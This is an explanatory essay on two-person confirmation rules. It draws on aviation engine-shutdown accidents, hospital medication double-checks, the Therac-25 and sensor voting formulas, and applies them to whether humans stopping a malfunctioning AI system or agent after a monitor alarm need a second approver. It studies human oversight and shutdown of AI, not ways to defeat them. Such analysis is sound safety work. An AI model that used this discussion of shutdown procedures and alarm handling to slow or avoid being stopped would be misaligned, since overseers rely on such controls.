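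Neither pilot had a sound basis for agreeing. The commander thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and what he knew of the air conditioning made him suspect the right engine. The first officer later couldn't remember what he had seen on the instruments. The recorders show that the right engine was running steadily while the left engine's fan speed, temperature and fuel flow fluctuated.

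Checking the vibration gauges could well have exposed the mistake, because the left engine's reading was at its maximum and stayed there for about three minutes after the shutdown. But the commander rarely looked at those gauges, which he considered unreliable. Vibration gauges had a poor record on older aircraft, though the newer system on this aircraft was better. The engine display was also new to both pilots, who had flown only 23 and 53 hours on the 737-400. When investigators surveyed pilots who used the display, 64% of those at British Midland said it did not draw attention effectively to rapid changes.

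The shaking stopped within two seconds of the crew closing the right throttle, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis. It probably stopped because they had disconnected the automatic throttle just beforehand, which let the damaged left engine settle at a slightly lower speed. Reducing power before shutting an engine down is a sensible test, but here it gave a false result.

The crew had time for a proper confirmation. They took 108 seconds between the order to throttle back and cutting off the fuel, and spent much of that on the radio. They then flew for more than sixteen minutes on the damaged engine, at low power for much of the descent, with the healthy one shut down. Many passengers had seen fire on the left and were puzzled when the commander announced trouble with the right engine, but none of them told the cabin crew. Three cabin attendants had also seen the fire, but said later that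 they hadn't heard him say "right". When the left engine failed, the pilots tried to restart the right one, but they had only 54 seconds before the crash.

A second confirmation would have helped at Kegworth only if it had made someone recheck the instruments. Asking the same two men to agree again would probably have produced the same answer.

### TransAsia 235: the other pilot has the right answer

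In the TransAsia accident, one pilot did identify the correct engine. Flight 235, a twin-propeller ATR 72, crashed into the Keelung River near Taipei's Songshan Airport on 4 February 2015, killing 43 of the 58 people on board. The official account is the *Aviation Occurrence Report* (2016) by Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council.

Shortly after take-off, the right propeller feathered automatically: its blades turned edge-on to the air and stopped producing useful thrust. Business & Commercial Aviation (2017) attributes this to a faulty solder joint between a sensor and the automatic feathering system. The aircraft could have continued on its left engine, but within about five seconds the captain who was flying began to reduce that engine's power. He shut it down 46 seconds after the right propeller feathered, according to AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015).

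The crew realised too late that both sides had lost power, and tried to restart the left engine. The South China Morning Post's *Pilot in crashed TransAsia flight shut down plane’s only working engine* reports that the captain said he had "pulled back the wrong side throttle" eight seconds before the crash. Just under two minutes had passed since the right propeller feathered.

According to FlightGlobal, the investigators concluded that the crew had not identified the failure before dealing with it, although their procedures required it. Business & Commercial Aviation points out that the page for an engine flameout at take-off in the airline's written procedure had 22 lines but no reminder to identify the failed engine. The aircraft's warning display, however, gave clear cues about which engine had failed.

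According to a case study by Code7700, a website for professional pilots, a first officer was observing and a second experienced captain sat in the right-hand seat. The second captain called out the correct throttle and briefly questioned what the pilot flying was doing. The pilot flying went ahead anyway, so the remark did not work as a confirmation. Code7700 suggests that the second captain could have been more assertive.

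A proper confirmation would have been much more likely to prevent the shutdown here than at Kegworth. If the pilot flying had kept his hand still until he heard "Confirmed", the other captain's doubt would have been enough to stop him. Waiting would have added little risk, because the aircraft was still climbing and the left engine was working. One reason to want that protection was the flying pilot's training record. He had failed a simulator check the year before, when examiners found "insufficient knowledge" of engine flameout.

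### Air India 171: ten seconds was too long

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed into buildings just after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground, and one passenger survived. India's official investigators have established that both fuel switches moved to "cutoff", but have not yet published a finding on why they moved.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025) puts lift-off at 08:08:39 UTC. About three seconds later, the two fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, and the engines began to slow. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The Bureau paraphrased this exchange and did not identify the speakers.

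The left engine's switch returned to "run" at 08:08:52, about ten seconds after it had left that position, and the right engine's followed four seconds later. Both engines relit automatically. The left one began to recover, but the right one kept losing speed. The flight recorder stopped at 08:09:11, 15 seconds after the second switch returned to "run".

The preliminary report also notes that in 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that some Boeing 737s had fuel switches with the locking feature disengaged. The 787's switches are similar in design. Air India had not carried out the inspections, which the agency recommended but did not require. The maintenance records showed no fuel switch defect on the aircraft since 2023, and the Bureau drew no connection between the locks and the crash.

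The preliminary report was still the latest official account at the end of November 2026. On 18 November the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was almost finished and asked it to adjourn a related case for two to three weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026). In July the Bureau had told the court that it expected a draft final report around October, for other countries to then review. The Federation of Indian Pilots has since asked investigators to examine an electrical failure on the same aircraft in 2022. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reports that the federation does not claim the failure caused the crash, and that no date has been set for the final report.

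A normal engine shutdown would have required confirmation, but no normal procedure calls for shutting down both engines three seconds after take-off. The published exchange contains no request for agreement, but it only paraphrases two remarks, and the pilots may have said more. Whether confirmation could have helped depends on the cause. If the switches moved, or appeared to move, because of a fault, a confirmation rule would have made no difference. If a person moved them, a rule that relied on that person to ask first might not have worked either. The accident shouldn't be counted for or against two-person confirmation until investigators establish the cause.

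The timings show that a reversible control can be of little use close to the ground. The switches went back to "run" and the engines relit, but the aircraft was too low for them to recover in time. At cruising altitude, the crew might have had minutes for the engines to recover.

### Two people in the cockpit at all times

Germanwings flight 9525 led to a different kind of two-person rule, which required a second person to be present but not to approve anything. On 24 March 2015, the captain left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Less than 30 seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He did not let the captain back in, and about ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

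The French investigators, the BEA, concluded that the co-pilot had planned the crash and decided to kill himself while alone in the cockpit. They also found that he had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times on the flight to Barcelona that morning, again while the captain was out. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors against hijackers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a person inside could keep the door locked even against someone who knew the emergency code. The locked door kept out the captain, who was the only person on board who could have recovered the flight.

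Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. Airlines in the United States already did this, usually by having a flight attendant stay in the cockpit while a pilot went to the lavatory.

Few flight attendants would notice that a pilot had selected the wrong altitude, but an attendant in the cockpit could open the door. On the Germanwings flight, that might have let the captain back in with minutes to spare, provided the co-pilot did not overpower the attendant first. Another person's presence might also have deterred the co-pilot from trying, though the fact that he acted when he was alone doesn't prove this.

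In July 2016, EASA relaxed its advice after reviewing how the rule had worked. Airlines could now decide whether to keep it, based on their own risk assessments. EASA told them to consider how they screened pilots psychologically, how stable their pilots' employment was, and whether a pilot in difficulty could get support. These measures aim to find a dangerous pilot before the flight, when the airline has far more time to act than an attendant would have in the cockpit.

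EASA also told airlines that kept the rule to define the second person's job, choose only suitably qualified crew, and deal with any risk that the person's presence created. An attendant in the cockpit may distract the pilot or knock a control, and can't help in the cabin if a passenger falls ill. The rule also gives more people access to the controls. When Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped it in 2017, they argued that having the pilot and attendant change places kept the cockpit door open for longer and made it easier to predict when the door would open, which could help a hijacker.

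Deliberate crashes by airline pilots are so rare that a year or two without one is almost no evidence of whether the rule works. Regulators and airlines therefore had to weigh a small risk on every flight against a very rare catastrophe. EASA's decision to let each airline choose seems reasonable on that evidence, though it doesn't show that the rule was useless.

### When a second confirmation is worth the wait

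The engine accidents suggest that a second confirmation is worth having only when people can't undo a wrong stop in time but can spare a few seconds before making it. Over Ahmedabad, a ten-second delay in reversing the shutdown was too long. People also need time to notice the mistake. The Kegworth crew had more than sixteen minutes to restart the right engine but didn't know they needed it.

Whether a shutdown needs a second person can change within a single take-off. Until the aircraft reaches its decision speed, V1, the crew can still stop on the runway. Many airlines let the captain make that decision alone, because a needless stop usually causes a delay and some hot brakes, whereas each second of discussion uses up runway. After V1, the crew normally continues even if an engine fails, because stopping is now more dangerous than continuing. The aircraft can leave the ground within seconds,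 as Air India 171 did six seconds after passing V1. Once safely airborne, the crew has time to confirm which engine to shut down.

When a wrong stop would be irreversible but there is no time for a second approval, safety depends on training and on equipment that makes an accidental stop difficult, such as locks and guards on the switches.

Accident records can't show how often confirmation works, because when a colleague stops a pilot from pulling the wrong lever, the aircraft lands and few people outside the airline hear about it. The Kegworth and TransAsia 235 accidents show two ways confirmation can fail. The second person may agree without looking at the evidence, or the first person may act without waiting for the answer.

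Whether shutting down an AI system needs a second person depends mainly on what happens to the service when the system stops. Suppose an ambulance service's AI system starts sending crews to the wrong addresses. If human dispatchers are ready to take over, one person should be able to stop the system immediately. A mistaken shutdown would slow the service for a few minutes, and staff could switch the system back on.

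If nobody can take over, stopping the system may leave a caller with a heart attack waiting for an ambulance that no one has sent. A ten-second check by a second person is then worthwhile, particularly if the fault may lie elsewhere, such as in the map database. The supervisor could name the component she intends to stop and have a colleague check it against the live calls before she acts. Meanwhile, she could hold new assignments for a person to approve, much as a pilot pulls an engine back to idle before cutting off its fuel. Better still, the ambulance service could keep trained dispatchers on every shift, so that one person could stop the system safely.

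## Does a second person catch the first person's mistakes?

Hospitals are a good place to measure how often a second check works, because nurses in a large hospital do thousands of these checks a week, and researchers can watch them or plant errors for the nurses to find. When the second person works out the answer separately, which hardly anyone does on a busy ward, they catch some mistakes that the first person missed, though fewer than one might expect.

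### Where hospitals require two people

Most of these checks come just before a patient receives something. *Identifying barriers and enablers for a robust independent second check of medication* reports that policy varies across the UK's National Health Service, but that many of its organisations require two people to check drugs that go into a vein or under the skin, controlled drugs such as morphine, and other drugs that could do serious harm. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara reported in *Double checking the administration of medicines* that the practice was standard in many British children's hospitals by 2012. A child's dose usually depends on weight, so somebody has to calculate it each time.

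Blood of the wrong group can kill, so before a transfusion two people often compare the patient's wristband with the label on the bag. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has also accepted a check by one person with a barcode scanner. In radiotherapy, a second physicist or a separate computer program recalculates the dose before treatment. A different method of calculation can expose a fault in the planning software that two people reading the same screen would probably miss.

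Johanna Westbrook, who directs a health research centre at Macquarie University, traces the earliest accounts of double-checking drugs to the United States in the 1960s. Hospitals there borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy, under which a duplicate part takes over if the first one fails. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) complains that the practice then spread worldwide without anyone testing whether it reduced errors on wards.

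### What makes a check independent

Suppose a doctor prescribes 0.1 milligrams of morphine per kilogram for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The dose should be 2 milligrams, but the nurse misplaces the decimal point and gets 20. If she holds up the syringe and asks a colleague, "Twenty milligrams, yes?", he hears her answer before doing any arithmetic and may simply agree. Researchers call this a primed check. In an independent double check, he would read the prescription, find the child's weight and calculate the dose himself before they compared results.

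Both nurses would still get the dose wrong if someone had written the wrong weight for the patient on the chart. The second nurse also knows whose work he is checking, and may trust an experienced colleague too readily. For that reason, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues doubt that a check on a real ward is ever truly independent (*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, 2020).

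### What nurses do on the ward

Koyama's team reviewed 13 studies. In those that measured how often nurses did the required check, the rate ranged from 52% to 97%, but only three of the 13 studies distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In one British children's hospital, where observers watched 2,000 doses, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time. They double-checked the dose calculation, where a second person might help most, 30% of the time, the lowest rate of any step. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

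In a large observational study published in 2021, Westbrook and her colleagues followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses in 2016. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and included a flow chart showing how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of those 3,563 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, the check was primed, meaning that the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check. For the rest, it was incomplete or missing.

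Doses that nurses had double-checked under this policy had 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 per 100 for doses that weren't double-checked. The rates are so high because the researchers counted almost any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The potential severity of the errors did not differ significantly either. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to tell whether independent checking works. The study does show that a hospital may gain little from requiring independent checks if the checks aren't independent in practice.

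The researchers got a different result for the 1,577 doses that did not require a second nurse. Nurses asked for one anyway in 416 cases, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. Perhaps people ask when they are unsure, so the second check happens where it is needed. But nobody assigned these checks at random, so the nurses who asked may have made fewer errors because they were more careful.

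### Do wards with double checks make fewer errors?

Two randomised trials on hospital wards don't settle whether a second nurse catches the first nurse's mistakes. Koyama and colleagues describe a 1992 trial on three Australian geriatric wards, which covered 129,234 doses of low-risk medicines. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two. Some of the error counts came from staff reports, and staff don't report every error. In a 2016 trial of 5,238 insulin injections, the apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the same nurse giving many injections. They also relied on nurses to report their own errors in the double-check group but searched records for errors in the other group, which would have made double-checking look more effective.

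The review found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors or harm. None of its 13 studies measured harm to patients. A study that did would have to be very large, because only about 1% to 4% of these errors hurt anyone. The rare catastrophes that might justify the practice are even harder to count.

A 24-bed children's intensive care unit in the United States replaced its mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs with single checks. In *Evaluating Independent Double Checks in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, Konwinski, Steenland and colleagues (2024) compared 37,968 doses over 40 months and found no significant change in reported drug errors, deaths or length of stay. A double check had taken 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.94. The study is useful evidence about the time saved but weaker evidence about safety, because a nurse who misses an error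 can't report it.

Reported errors can easily mislead us about whether double-checking works. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only the riskiest drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked every drug. Checking some drugs can hardly be worse than checking none, so the units probably differed in their patients or in how readily they reported mistakes.

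A better answer may come from a five-year British programme that began in January 2025. According to Halligan (2025), it will develop a safe way for one nurse to check medicines alone, then test in a trial whether this saves money without harming more patients.

### What happens when researchers plant the errors

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses as they treated a simulated patient. Some pairs had a drug that required a double check, and others had one that did not. The researchers planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose, so they knew exactly how many errors there were to find.

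Nurses caught the wrong drug more often than the wrong dose. All the double-checking nurses found the wrong drug, compared with 54% in the single-check group. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% in the single-check group. Nurses can spot the wrong drug by reading the label, but they have to do a calculation to spot the wrong dose. The trial was small, and the difference for doses could have been chance. The double check was also for insulin and the single check for midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be warier of insulin regardless of the checking policy. Within the double-check group, nurses who checked independently found both errors more often than those who primed each other.

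A larger trial in 2026, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, tested independence directly. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair used both independent double-checking and single-checking, in random order, and had to find errors among 1,160 doses.

| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse alone | Errors found with an independent double check |
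|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The improvement among experienced nurses was large and unlikely to be due to chance. The fall among newer nurses was small enough that it could have been due to chance. An independent check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

If one nurse misses about a third of the errors, two nurses whose misses were unrelated would together miss about a ninth and catch 89%. The pairs caught only 78%, so the two nurses must often have missed the same errors or paid less attention when working together. Any second approval is less valuable when the two people's mistakes are linked in this way.

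Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. Westbrook led the Sydney study and the 2026 trial, co-wrote the Koyama review, and now campaigns for hospitals to end mandatory double-checking. But her 2026 trial is some of the best evidence that an independent check can help.

### Why a second person misses the mistake

In the 2026 trial, newer nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they checked first in a pair. The trial paper calls this social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the job. The first nurse expects the second to catch anything she misses, while the second may assume that the first was careful.

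A checker who notices a problem may not speak up if the other person is more senior. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a New Zealand study in which junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. In some pairs in the Douglass trial, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured her or hurried her along, so the first nurse would probably have done better alone.

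People also sign without looking, particularly when they do the same check many times a day. One cancer centre in Singapore dropped its mandatory check amid concerns that it had become a "ritualistic chant".

Even two people who talk through the details can miss a mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs remained when the nurses began their double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong, but neither noticed the error.

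### Sagan's case against adding people

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly that adding guards may not make nuclear sites safer. Unlike a spare pump, a guard who knows that others are on duty may leave the watching to them. An extra guard could also be the insider who helps thieves, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

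The first danger contributed to the deaths of 26 people on 14 April 1994, when two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The lead pilot had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two", meaning that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Iraqi.

Defenders of double-checking reply that the fault lies in how people do it. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient safety body, responded to the Koyama review with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which argues that hospitals should keep using the checks judiciously. NursingCenter's summary of the dispute (2019) notes that six of the 13 studies did not test for a link between double-checking and errors.

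The 2026 trial partly supports them, since experienced nurses did much better when the researchers enforced independence. But according to Westbrook, the nurses in that trial overwhelmingly said that such checks were not feasible on a busy ward. A hospital can't claim the benefit of a check that its staff have no time to do. It would make more sense to reserve independent checks for a few dangerous decisions and give people enough time to do them. Shutting down a major AI system might be rare enough to qualify, but on-call staff who dismiss alarms all night are in much the same position as the nurses.

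### The Therac-25 and the proceed key

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Faulty software caused the overdoses, but in several cases the machine stopped by itself and the operator restarted it.

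The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped often. The screen showed "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual didn't explain. For many faults the machine only paused, and the operator could resume by pressing "P" for "proceed", up to five times before a full reset was required. Staff at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Nearly all the interruptions were harmless, so operators learned to press the key.

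On 21 March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, corrected a typing mistake in a patient's settings and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and showing that it had delivered 6 units of radiation out of 202. She pressed "P" to proceed. The first burst had already given the patient, who died five months later, roughly a hundred times his prescribed dose, and the second hit him as he was trying to get off the table. The room's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken, so she learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

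The manufacturer's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, and one told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic put it back into use, and on 11 April the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again while treating another patient, who died within a month. This time she and the hospital's physicist stayed at the console until they could produce the fault at will, and they found that it depended on how quickly she edited the settings.

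Requiring a second operator to approve each press of "P" would probably have helped little, because he would have seen the same reassuring display and stopped reading it after a few dozen approvals. The physicist succeeded because he had time to investigate and didn't accept the machine's reading as an explanation. The manufacturer eventually changed the software so that dose-related faults forced a full reset, which made restarting slower and the message harder to dismiss.

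### When the patient can't wait

A second nurse is often unavailable when a patient is getting worse. Of 48 nurses surveyed at a British children's hospital, 31 said that they sometimes had no second nurse and that this reduced double-checking. A Japanese study of transfusions found that nurses followed the two-person procedure less often in emergencies. Zhao and colleagues, who reviewed both studies, advise hospitals to reserve the two-person requirement for higher-risk situations and to make sure a second checker can come quickly.

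Some rules make exceptions for urgent cases. The Joint Commission's standards have long required a pharmacist to review a prescription before a nurse takes the drug from the ward's stock, except when the delay would harm the patient. This exception matters most for the dangerous drugs that usually require a second check, because those are often the ones a collapsing patient needs. If nobody is near, the nurse can still check each step twice herself, which Pfeiffer and colleagues, who study patient safety in Switzerland, count as a form of double-checking. She will catch some slips but may well repeat a misunderstanding.

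Nearly all of this research concerns checks before a treatment starts, when waiting usually does less harm than it would in an emergency shutdown. The nurses have a prescription to compare with the syringe, whereas engineers facing a strange alarm may have no such reference. The studies can therefore help predict whether a second engineer would notice the first one's mistake, but they can't show that waiting for the second engineer is worthwhile.

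Hospitals treat stopping a transfusion differently from starting one. Two people may check the bag of blood beforehand, but if the patient starts struggling to breathe, the nurse at the bedside stops the transfusion at once and then calls for help. Staff then recheck the wristband and the label, and they don't reconnect the bag while the cause is in doubt.

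## How do the number of approvers and the delay change the risk?

If a nurse had to find a colleague before stopping a transfusion, she would make fewer needless stops, but some patients would receive more of the wrong blood. Whether requiring a second person is worthwhile depends on how often people misjudge an emergency, whether two people tend to misjudge the same ones, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how long the second person takes to arrive. Simple arithmetic can combine these factors. The inputs below are illustrative, not measurements of how people respond to AI alarms.

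### Two errors and four rules

Suppose an alarm goes off about an AI agent, and the engineer on call has to decide whether to stop the agent. Let *f* be the chance of a false stop when the alarm is harmless, and *m* the chance of a missed stop when the emergency is real. In this example, *f* is 0.05 and *m* is 0.10.

A colleague with the same error rates now joins her, and their mistakes are independent. Under an either-may-stop rule, they miss an emergency only if both miss it, which has probability *m* × *m*, or 0.01. They avoid a false stop only if both leave the agent alone. Each does so with probability 1 − *f*, so the probability of a false stop is 1 − (1 − *f*)², or 0.0975.

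Under dual approval, a false stop requires a mistake by both approvers, which has a chance of *f*², but a mistake by either one is enough to cause a missed stop.

With a two-of-three quorum, a false stop happens if exactly two people are wrong or if all three are. There are three possible pairs, each with probability *f*²(1 − *f*), and the chance that all three are wrong is *f*³, so the total chance of a false stop is 3*f*² − 2*f*³. The same reasoning gives the chance of a missed stop.

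| Rule | Chance of a false stop | Chance of a missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| One person | *f* = 0.05 | *m* = 0.10 |
| Either-may-stop (one of two) | 1 − (1 − *f*)² = 0.0975 | *m*² = 0.01 |
| Dual approval (two of two) | *f*² = 0.0025 | 1 − (1 − *m*)² = 0.19 |
| Two-of-three quorum | 3*f*² − 2*f*³ = 0.00725 | 3*m*² − 2*m*³ = 0.028 |

When a stop needs approval from *k* of *n* people, the chance of a false stop is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *f*ʲ (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. The chance of a missed stop is the same sum with *m* in place of *f* and *j* starting at *n* − *k* + 1, the smallest number of people who can block a stop by not approving it.

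In the example, requiring both people to approve a shutdown makes false stops 20 times rarer but nearly doubles missed stops. Letting either person stop the system makes missed stops ten times rarer but nearly doubles false stops. The two-of-three quorum makes fewer errors of both kinds than one person deciding alone, but it needs a third person to look at every alarm.

### The same choice with sensors

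Refineries and chemical plants face this choice with sensors. A pressure sensor may shut the plant down for no reason, which engineers call a spurious trip, or it may fail to react when the pressure is dangerous. Designers often fit several sensors and set how many must vote for a shutdown. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (Kenexis, 2018) explains that "2oo3" means two devices out of three must vote for a trip. In the same notation, 1oo2 is an either-may-stop rule and 2oo2 is dual approval. Designers choose a rule by weighing the level of safety they need against the frequency and cost of spurious trips.

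An example in the refining magazine PTQ (2024) starts with a single device that fails in 1 of every 100 emergencies and causes one false shutdown a century. If either of two devices can trigger a shutdown (1oo2), failures drop to about 1 in 7,700 but false shutdowns double. If both must agree (2oo2), false shutdowns drop to one in 10,000 years but failures double. If two of three must agree (2oo3), the system fails in 4 of every 10,000 emergencies and causes about three false shutdowns in 10,000 years. This is better than a single device on both measures, though PTQ notes that it is no better than 1oo2 at catching emergencies or than 2oo2 at avoiding false shutdowns.

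The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out more detailed formulas from IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The formula for the chance that separate faults defeat the system has a factor of 2 for 1oo2 and 6 for 2oo3. The 2oo3 factor is three times as large, as with *m*² and 3*m*² in the table above, because three devices contain three pairs that can fail together.

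The standard also adds a term for common-cause failures, which disable several devices at once, such as dirt clogging a whole batch of sensors. This term is the same for 1oo2 and 2oo3, because a third sensor of the same kind doesn't help if the dirt clogs all three.

The vote-counting formulas for sensors also apply to people, but people add more delay and a recurring expense. Electronic voting takes a fraction of a second, while engineers need minutes to reach a view. A plant buys its third sensor once, but a company that wants three engineers awake overnight has to pay them every night.

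### When both people make the same mistake

People have common causes of failure too. In the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (NUREG/CR-1278), written for the US nuclear regulator, Swain and Guttmann (1980) proposed a way to estimate the effect of these causes. They considered it "most unusual" for the errors of a worker and a checker to be completely unrelated.

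The handbook has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Let *N* be the second person's error rate when working alone. Under moderate dependence, if the first person makes a mistake, the chance that the second person makes it too rises to (1 + 6*N*)/7, which is one-seventh of the way from *N* to 1.

For missed stops *N* is 0.10, so if the engineer misses an emergency, her colleague also misses it with probability 1.6/7, or about 0.23. The chance that both miss it is 0.10 × 0.23, or about 0.023, more than double the 0.01 for independent people. For false stops *N* is 0.05, and the colleague's error rate rises to about 0.19 when the engineer is wrong. The rate of false stops under dual approval is therefore about 0.009, nearly four times the 0.0025 for independent people.

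The other levels work in the same way, but with different weights. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the weights for low and high dependence as one-twentieth and one-half. This is how they change the example:

| Dependence | Either-may-stop: false, missed | Dual approval: false, missed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.098, 0.010 | 0.003, 0.190 |
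| Low | 0.095, 0.015 | 0.005, 0.186 |
| Moderate | 0.091, 0.023 | 0.009, 0.177 |
| High | 0.074, 0.055 | 0.026, 0.145 |
| Complete | 0.050, 0.100 | 0.050, 0.100 |

As dependence rises, both rules become more like leaving the decision to one person. At complete dependence the second person adds nothing except delay.

Swain and Guttmann expected more dependence between people with similar status, training and responsibilities, and between tasks close together in time and place. Two engineers from the same team who look at the same dashboard within a minute of each other fit that description well. When an analyst can't decide between two levels of dependence, the handbook recommends the higher one.

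The handbook uses a tax return to show how a check can become more independent. Someone who adds a column of figures twice from top to bottom will probably repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom up the second time helps, and starting afresh the next day helps more. But someone who misread an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably misread it again the next day. Similarly, an engineer who reads different logs from the ones her colleague read may catch his mistake, but not if they both misunderstand what the agent had permission to do.

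Ignoring dependence can make a system look far safer than it is. In one of the handbook's examples, a technician calibrates three instruments with test equipment that he may have set up wrongly. If each instrument had an independent 1% chance of error, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But a faulty setup, which also has a 1% chance, affects all three. Swain and Guttmann estimated that he would notice the pattern nine times out of ten, which leaves all three wrong one time in a thousand. Two engineers relying on the same misleading dashboard could similarly make the same mistake.

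### How good is the dependence formula?

Little evidence supports the weights. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values and said that much of the handbook rested on their own judgement. They focused mainly on successive tasks by one person, and had most confidence in their estimates for routine work. They called applications to unusual conditions "highly speculative", and an emergency shutdown of an AI system is an unusual condition.

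More than forty years later, analysts still use the same equations. Yang and Park tried to measure dependence among student operators running a simulated reactor start-up. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated weight ranged from about 20% to 100%, so even the lowest was above the 14% for moderate dependence. However, each estimate came from 12 to 16 runs, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. Because all eight pairs had at least one such double failure, they may overstate how strong dependence usually is. Yang and Park describe their analysis as preliminary.

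The 2026 hospital trial with planted errors gives a more relevant figure because it involved two people. The miss rates of single nurses and pairs correspond to a weight of about 49% in the handbook's formula, almost exactly "high" dependence. Some of that may reflect social loafing rather than nurses being fooled by the same things. Either way, assuming moderate dependence could be optimistic for two engineers.

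Herberger and Boring (2016) point out in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that an error may also make a later success more likely, as when someone who has just made a mistake takes extra care. In 2021 the NRC published a newer model of dependence, based on how a first failure changes the situation that people face afterwards. An analyst using it would check, for example, whether the first engineer's wrong diagnosis had already sent her colleague to the wrong logs.

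### What each mistake costs

The error rates alone aren't enough to choose the best rule, because a false stop and a missed stop rarely do equal harm. The choice also depends on how many alarms are real. For example, if one alarm in ten is real, 1,000 alarms include 100 emergencies and 900 harmless ones.

One person acting alone makes 45 false stops and misses 10 emergencies. With dual approval, there are about 2 false stops and 19 missed emergencies. Dual approval therefore prevents 42.75 false stops, on average, but misses 9 more emergencies. It is worth having only if a false stop does more than 9/42.75, or about 0.21, times as much harm as a missed emergency. This calculation does not account for any delay.

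If *p* is the share of alarms that are real, the general break-even ratio is

*p* *m*(1 − *m*) / [(1 − *p*) *f*(1 − *f*)].

An either-may-stop rule has the same break-even ratio, 0.21, because compared with one person it adds as many false stops as dual approval removes (42.75) and removes as many missed stops as dual approval adds (9). Of the three rules, either-may-stop has the lowest expected loss below that ratio and dual approval has the lowest above it. If a second person is equally good, costs nothing and is available immediately, leaving the decision to one person can at best tie with the other rules.

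Moderate dependence doesn't change the break-even ratio either, provided it is equally strong for both kinds of mistake. In that case, it reduces both the benefit and the drawback of a second person by one seventh.

Suppose that a missed stop costs £100,000. The average cost per alarm, before any delay, would be:

| Rule | If a false stop costs £10,000 | If a false stop costs £50,000 |
|---|---|---|
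| One person | £1,450 | £3,250 |
| Either-may-stop | £978 | £4,488 |
| Dual approval | £1,923 | £2,013 |
| Two-of-three quorum | £345 | £606 |

The quorum is the cheapest option in both columns. With these error rates, it remains the cheapest as long as the cost of a false stop is between about 2% and nearly four times the cost of a missed stop. But the table leaves out the third person's wages and assumes that three people can judge independently.

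Whether dual approval is worthwhile depends as much on the share of alarms that are real as on the harm from each kind of error. If only one alarm in 100 is real, dual approval is worthwhile once a false stop does about 2% as much harm as a missed stop. If half are real, a false stop has to do nearly twice as much harm as a missed one. An overcautious monitor can therefore make dual approval look worthwhile when the company might do better to fix the monitor.

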